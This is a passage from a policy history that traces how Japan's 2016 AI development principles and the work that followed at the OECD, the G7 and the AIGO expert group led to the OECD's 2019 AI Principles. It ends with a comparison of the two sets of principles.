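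Two more difficulties came up on 13 December, after the forum. Harumichi Yuasa, a professor at a graduate school of information security, supported the transparency principle but asked who would pay for the logs and where they would be stored. According to the MIC minutes, he noted that Japanese law could hardly be used to check logs held on foreign servers, and that privacy practice had so far favoured keeping as few logs as possible. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN suggested testing systems in simulations as well as making their operation verifiable. Simulation could matter a great deal for the car, because a system that has learned to drive from data may not contain an explicit *w*. Engineers would have to infer its priorities from what it did in many simulated crashes.

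### Carblanc's plan and Hirano's report

Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, closed the forum with a plan. The OECD would do analytical work on AI in 2017 and hold a discussion with governments, business and other interested groups that September. If the committee's members agreed, it could then consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. Neither ministerial meeting had set out such a plan. The OECD broadly followed it, although the last step came later than she had suggested.

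The timetable was realistic compared with those of earlier OECD guidelines, which MIC's staff had set out in their November paper. The security guidelines took 22 months from the first expert meeting in January 1991 to adoption by the Council. The cryptography guidelines took about 13 months from an American proposal in February 1996, and the privacy guidelines took more than two and a half years. A group of experts drafted all three, a step that is missing from both accounts of Carblanc's remarks.

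The second account is a Japanese report, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム報告*, which Hirano (2016) presented to MIC's main AI conference on 15 December, four weeks after the forum. According to Hirano, Carblanc started from Japan's proposal for international guidelines. The OECD and Japan would jointly host a symposium in September or October 2017, CDEP would discuss the matter in November, and if the reaction was positive, she wanted to start the process towards a Recommendation in 2018. The OECD's summary does not mention a joint host, lists the United States, Britain and the Partnership on AI alongside Japan as sources to build on, and treats the Recommendation as one of two options. In both accounts, the final step depends on the member governments.

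Hirano was pleased with the reception. He reported that people had to stand at the back, although he had heard that the forum usually had many empty seats, and that Wyckoff had spoken approvingly of Japan's efforts. Hirano felt that the audience was generally favourable to the eight principles and that those who commented were particularly interested in transparency, ethics and controllability. According to MIC's minutes of the December meeting, he added that most questions were about transparency and ethics, and that he sensed a concern about control behind them.

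He was hardly a neutral observer, since he had helped draft the principles, was now in charge of revising them, and was reporting to the ministry that promoted them. He had ended his own talk in Paris by stressing Japan's wish to contribute to guidelines that the OECD and the wider world could accept. The room was probably full, as he said, but his account of its mood, which he presented only as an impression, deserves more caution. Kurosaka made a more modest claim, telling the subcommittee that most people favoured an international discussion of how to respond to AI networking, which is not the same as approving Japan's text.

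The OECD's summary lists the eight principles as part of Hirano's talk and does not record that participants approved them. It records that participants encouraged the OECD to develop general AI guidelines, and that some wanted international guidelines together with national laws suited to each culture, even if products took longer to reach the market. The Secretariat headed this part of the summary "Articulating common principles for AI would be timely".

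## From the forum to the expert group, 2017 to 2018

The OECD took the steps in Carblanc's plan, though most of them came later than she had hoped. The discussion with outside groups, planned for September 2017, took place at the end of October. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group, which first met that September. Carblanc had thought a draft Recommendation was possible in 2018, and the Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The analytical work was delayed the longest. She had planned it as the first step, in 2017, but the main report came out in June 2019, a month after the Recommendation.

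### AI in the committee's programme, and who paid for it

In 2017 and 2018 the OECD handled AI within Going Digital, its two-year project on digital transformation. Karine Perset, the Secretariat analyst who worked on AI, described CDEP's plans at a session of the Internet Governance Forum in December 2017. According to the official report, IGF's *AI* (2017), the committee was only "beginning its analytical work on AI". It was taking stock of opportunities, problems and existing initiatives, and planned to look for ways to measure AI's effects and to consider high-level principles.

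Japan may have paid for part of this. *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, a set of slides by Wyckoff (2023), includes a line on Takamatsu that reads "Annex on AI Research Guidelines which fund OECD work". Taken literally, this means the annex brought the OECD money, but the annex does not mention money, and its entry on AI does not mention the OECD. "Fund" could be a slip for "found", or Wyckoff may have been thinking of a separate Japanese contribution. Such a contribution would not be unusual, since OECD members often pay extra for projects they want.

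Japan's help with staff is easier to establish. The IGF programme lists Yuki Yokomori, an MIC official on secondment to the OECD, as a co-proposer of the December session. Nobuhisa Nishigata, whose career had been at MIC, worked on AI at the OECD from 2017 to 2021. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, he says he helped to scope and develop the AI Principles. A ministry that lends an official usually keeps paying the salary, so Japan probably bore some of the cost, if only through salaries.

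### Japan's draft guidelines of July 2017

MIC meanwhile rewrote its own principles. Japan wrote MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration* as the G7's 2016 president. In it, MIC promised to take the initiative on development principles with the OECD and suggested that the discussion might need to focus on the benefits of AI networking. On 28 July 2017 the ministry announced the resulting "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

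The eight principles had become nine with the addition of collaboration, under which developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. This principle follows from the idea of AI networking and is the only one of the nine that MIC presented mainly as a way to promote benefits.

*Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives one-line versions of the older principles, which had also changed. Developers now had only to "pay attention to" transparency, controllability and security, rather than ensure them. This largely removed the odd ranking of human control above safety, but only by weakening the firmer duties. Accountability also became something developers should "make efforts to fulfill".

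The transparency principle became more specific and now means that people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and that its judgements can be explained. At least the first requirement is practical, because engineers can record inputs and outputs even if they do not fully understand the software. The safety principle now covers property as well as life and body.

Five "basic philosophies" precede the principles. They describe the guidelines as non-binding, call for technological neutrality and warn against excessive burdens on developers. Governments or companies that had feared binding rules in 2016 would have found this version much easier to accept. None of the nine one-line principles deals with discrimination.

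### The Turin annex

Takaichi had promised concrete achievements by the next G7 ministers' meeting, which Italy held in Turin in September 2017. The ministers devoted an annex to AI (G7, 2017). In it, they credit Takamatsu with starting the debate and mention MIC's guidelines, in brackets, as an example of the exchanges that followed. They do not endorse the guidelines or ask for any others, and they mention accountability, transparency, privacy and safety only as subjects under discussion. The ministers want a "human-centric" approach to AI, a term Carblanc had used in summing up the forum.

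In the last sentence, the ministers look forward to more dialogue and a better understanding of AI cooperation, "supported by the OECD". A month later Douglas Frantz, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (Frantz, 2017) that the G7 had "mandated" the organisation to help ensure an open dialogue. This was a generous reading, because the ministers had promised to play their own part in that dialogue and had given the OECD a supporting role. Even so, they had linked the OECD to AI in an agreed text, which Japan had not achieved at Takamatsu.

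The OECD had probably influenced the annex already. In its summary of the 2016 forum, the OECD wrote that AI could help with global challenges "such as those related to the environment, transportation or health" by spotting complex cause-and-effect relationships. The annex has the same phrase, followed by the same explanation. Its sentence on efficiency, costs and better decisions is also close to the OECD's. The summary is dated February 2017, so the drafters most likely worked from it or from notes that OECD staff gave them.

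### The *Digital Economy Outlook*

The OECD's first substantial analysis of AI after the forum appeared in the *Digital Economy Outlook*, its biennial survey of digital policy and markets. CDEP approved the text for release on 27 July 2017, one day before MIC released its guidelines. AI shares a chapter with blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. The OECD brought in three outside authors to write it: Primavera De Filippi, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had spoken at the forum.

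In the chapter's abstract, the OECD describes AI as "machines performing human-like cognitive functions". Forum participants had used a similar definition, based on functions that people associate with human intelligence. Both definitions depend on a comparison with people, so what counts as AI can change whenever people change their minds about which tasks need intelligence. The Council avoided this problem in 2019 by defining an AI system as one that, for objectives that humans set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

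The paper also replaced the forum's "applied AI" with "artificial narrow intelligence" and contrasted it with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The OECD later reused this account in its main report. According to the paper, an AGI would be able to learn from reading and experience, form concepts, invent things and cope with the unexpected. It reported that experts disagreed widely about AGI but agreed that its arrival, "perhaps sometime during the 21st century", would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of narrow AI. Bryson had called AGI a myth at the forum, so the OECD was now taking the possibility somewhat more seriously, though it based no policy on it.

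The executive summary has one paragraph on AI. The OECD wrote that AI already outperformed people at some cognitive tasks and could increase productivity, but that it raised questions about work, skills, transparency, responsibility, liability, safety and security. Nearly all of these topics had come up at the forum, as had discrimination, which the paragraph does not mention.

### The conference of October 2017

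The discussion Carblanc had planned became a two-day conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Hirano had reported that Japan would be joint host, and Tsuchiya's slides describe it as an OECD conference "with MIC". It had more than 40 speakers, according to CSISAC (2017), compared with eleven at the forum. The trade unions had no speaker in 2016, but this time Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union was on the panel in the OECD's *Future of Work* session.

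OECD officials used breast cancer detection to illustrate AI's promise. Frantz wrote before the conference that combining algorithms with pathologists' data had cut the error rate from 3.5% to 0.5%. A week after the conference, Mari Kiviniemi of the OECD gave the World Policy Conference a third figure, an error rate of 7.5% for machines alone. The algorithm alone was therefore worse than the pathologists, and the gain came from using both. With this figure, the example better supports the view IBM had defended at the forum, that AI is an aid to human judgement.

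The OECD took until August 2018 to publish a summary. According to the abstract of *AI*, there was broad agreement that AI's rapid development required national and international policy frameworks. Speakers wanted policy to help AI adoption and provide safeguards. Their main concerns included transparency, privacy abuses and discrimination by algorithms, which were much more prominent than in the *Outlook*.

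The term "policy framework" was vague, however. Participants in the December session were more specific and agreed on the need for AI principles with support from governments, companies, civil society and researchers. But the OECD and MIC had organised that session, and a Japanese vice-minister had just presented the nine principles, so the audience was sympathetic.

According to Digital Watch's *AI* (2017), Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft argued there that ethics depends too much on the society that defines it to govern AI, and preferred principles such as trust, justice, security and privacy. Societies also disagree about justice, so replacing ethics with principles does not remove the problem. It may still make an international text easier to negotiate, because governments can agree on a principle and interpret it under their own laws.

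In its assessment of 14 November, TUAC (2017) took the conference as evidence that the unions were not alone in worrying about AI's effects on jobs and society. It considered general AI a long way off and concentrated on "narrow" systems such as translation and predictive analytics. It warned that the public would not accept "radical widespread disruption led by a few" and wanted a "just transition" for workers, a framework the unions had first developed for climate policy.

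TUAC asked for the OECD's future work to include ethical and operational standards for the design, spread and use of AI, as well as "regulatory parameters". The unions had not mentioned AI by name at Cancún, but their request was now close to Japan's, with more emphasis on regulation and workers.

### How the committee set up AIGO

According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), CDEP agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI", with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. The note does not give the exact date or identify who made the proposal. It attributes the decision to the OECD's earlier work, which had shown the need for a stable international policy environment. In his slides, Wyckoff attributes it mainly to the October conference.

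The group, known as AIGO, had a more limited task than the experts who had drafted the OECD's earlier guidelines. It would work out what the principles should cover, and the committee would then draft the Recommendation. AIGO was informal (OECD, 2024) and was separate from the official working party on AI governance that has used the same abbreviation since 2022.

More than 50 experts eventually took part. Wonki Min of South Korea, who had succeeded Andersen as chair of CDEP, also chaired AIGO. The OECD lists Sudoh and Hirano, who had led the study group behind the eight principles, as Japan's two members. Hodes, Miailhe, Nguyen and Colclough were also members, as were Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind.

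AIGO first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reported that the principles would probably range from democratic values to operational parameters for AI systems and guidelines for government policy. The unions' demands included a right to explanation, audits for bias and compulsory testing in simulations. They complained that many proposals to address AI's social effects were limited to education and training.

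A Recommendation was still not certain on 10 October, when Perset and Nishigata put a question mark after it in slides listing the OECD's current work. They described the main analytical report, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, as forthcoming, with sections on the technology, its economics, measurement, policy questions and existing national initiatives. Some results were ready. AI start-ups had attracted about $15 billion in private equity in 2017, nearly double the year before, and their share of all private equity investment in start-ups had risen from 3% in 2011 to 12%.

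The report and the principles developed in parallel. The Czech Academy of Sciences dates the report's publication to June 2019, late enough for it to draw on the work of an AIGO subgroup, set up in November 2018, that worked on definitions.

### Japan's eight principles and the OECD's five

The Recommendation of May 2019 contains five values-based principles and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation. Japan's eight principles were for developers and had no equivalent to the recommendations to governments. The table compares them with the five values-based principles.

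| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Closest of Japan's principles, 2016 | Main additions in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None | Reducing inequality; protecting the environment |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Ethics; privacy; part of controllability | Rule of law, human rights, non-discrimination, labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Telling people when they are dealing with AI; letting them challenge its results |
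| Robustness, security and safety | Security; safety | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility for those who deploy or operate AI, as well as developers |

The OECD's 2019 text dropped user assistance as a separate principle and weakened controllability the most. Japan had wanted developers to ensure human control, but the Council mentions only a "capacity for human determination", as an example of the safeguards that may suit a given context. The OECD text therefore contains less about losing control of AI than Japan's single line did.

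The overlap in the rest of the table is weak evidence that the OECD copied Japan. Japan had itself used OECD guidelines on privacy and security as models, and the Council cites its standards in both fields in its 2019 preamble. IBM and Microsoft had also presented similar lists at the forum. The preamble mentions neither Takamatsu nor MIC's guidelines, and it cites the Cancún Declaration only as one of several existing OECD texts.

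The OECD's policy database has an entry, *AI R&D Guidelines*, that lists MIC's 2017 draft under all five OECD principles. These labels came later than the draft and are very broad. They include inclusive growth, which none of MIC's nine principles mentions.

Japan's influence on the process is much better documented. Japan pressed for the subject, supported the forum, held the conference with the OECD, lent staff and sent two people who had helped write its principles to AIGO. Any of these people could have shaped the 2019 wording, but so could the other members. The additions on discrimination and labour rights are closer to what civil society and the unions had asked for.

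### What officials said later

Recent accounts by officials give Japan more credit than the OECD's 2019 background note, which starts its history with the 2016 forum and does not mention Takamatsu. In his 2023 slides, Wyckoff put Takamatsu under the heading "How it began" and wrote that people there had "started to think about principles for AI". He attended the meeting, so his account carries some weight, though the slides were about the G7's role in governing AI. Nishigata, back at MIC, wrote in 2023 that Japan had "initiated the G7 discussion on AI", which the Turin annex supports. Sheehan's remark about Japan's "good push" came in 2024.

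Japan proposed eight AI principles of its own in 2016, but the OECD did not begin to scope its principles until 2018. Digital Watch's summary *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (June 2025) reports that Yoichi Iida, the Japanese chair of the OECD's digital committee, noted Japan's role in proposing "the OECD AI principles in 2016", which overstates what Japan proposed that year.

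The OECD revised its AI Principles in 2024, and they are still a non-binding Recommendation in 2026. The OECD has also been developing a toolkit, which Costa Rica initiated, for governments that accept the principles but have trouble turning them into policy.
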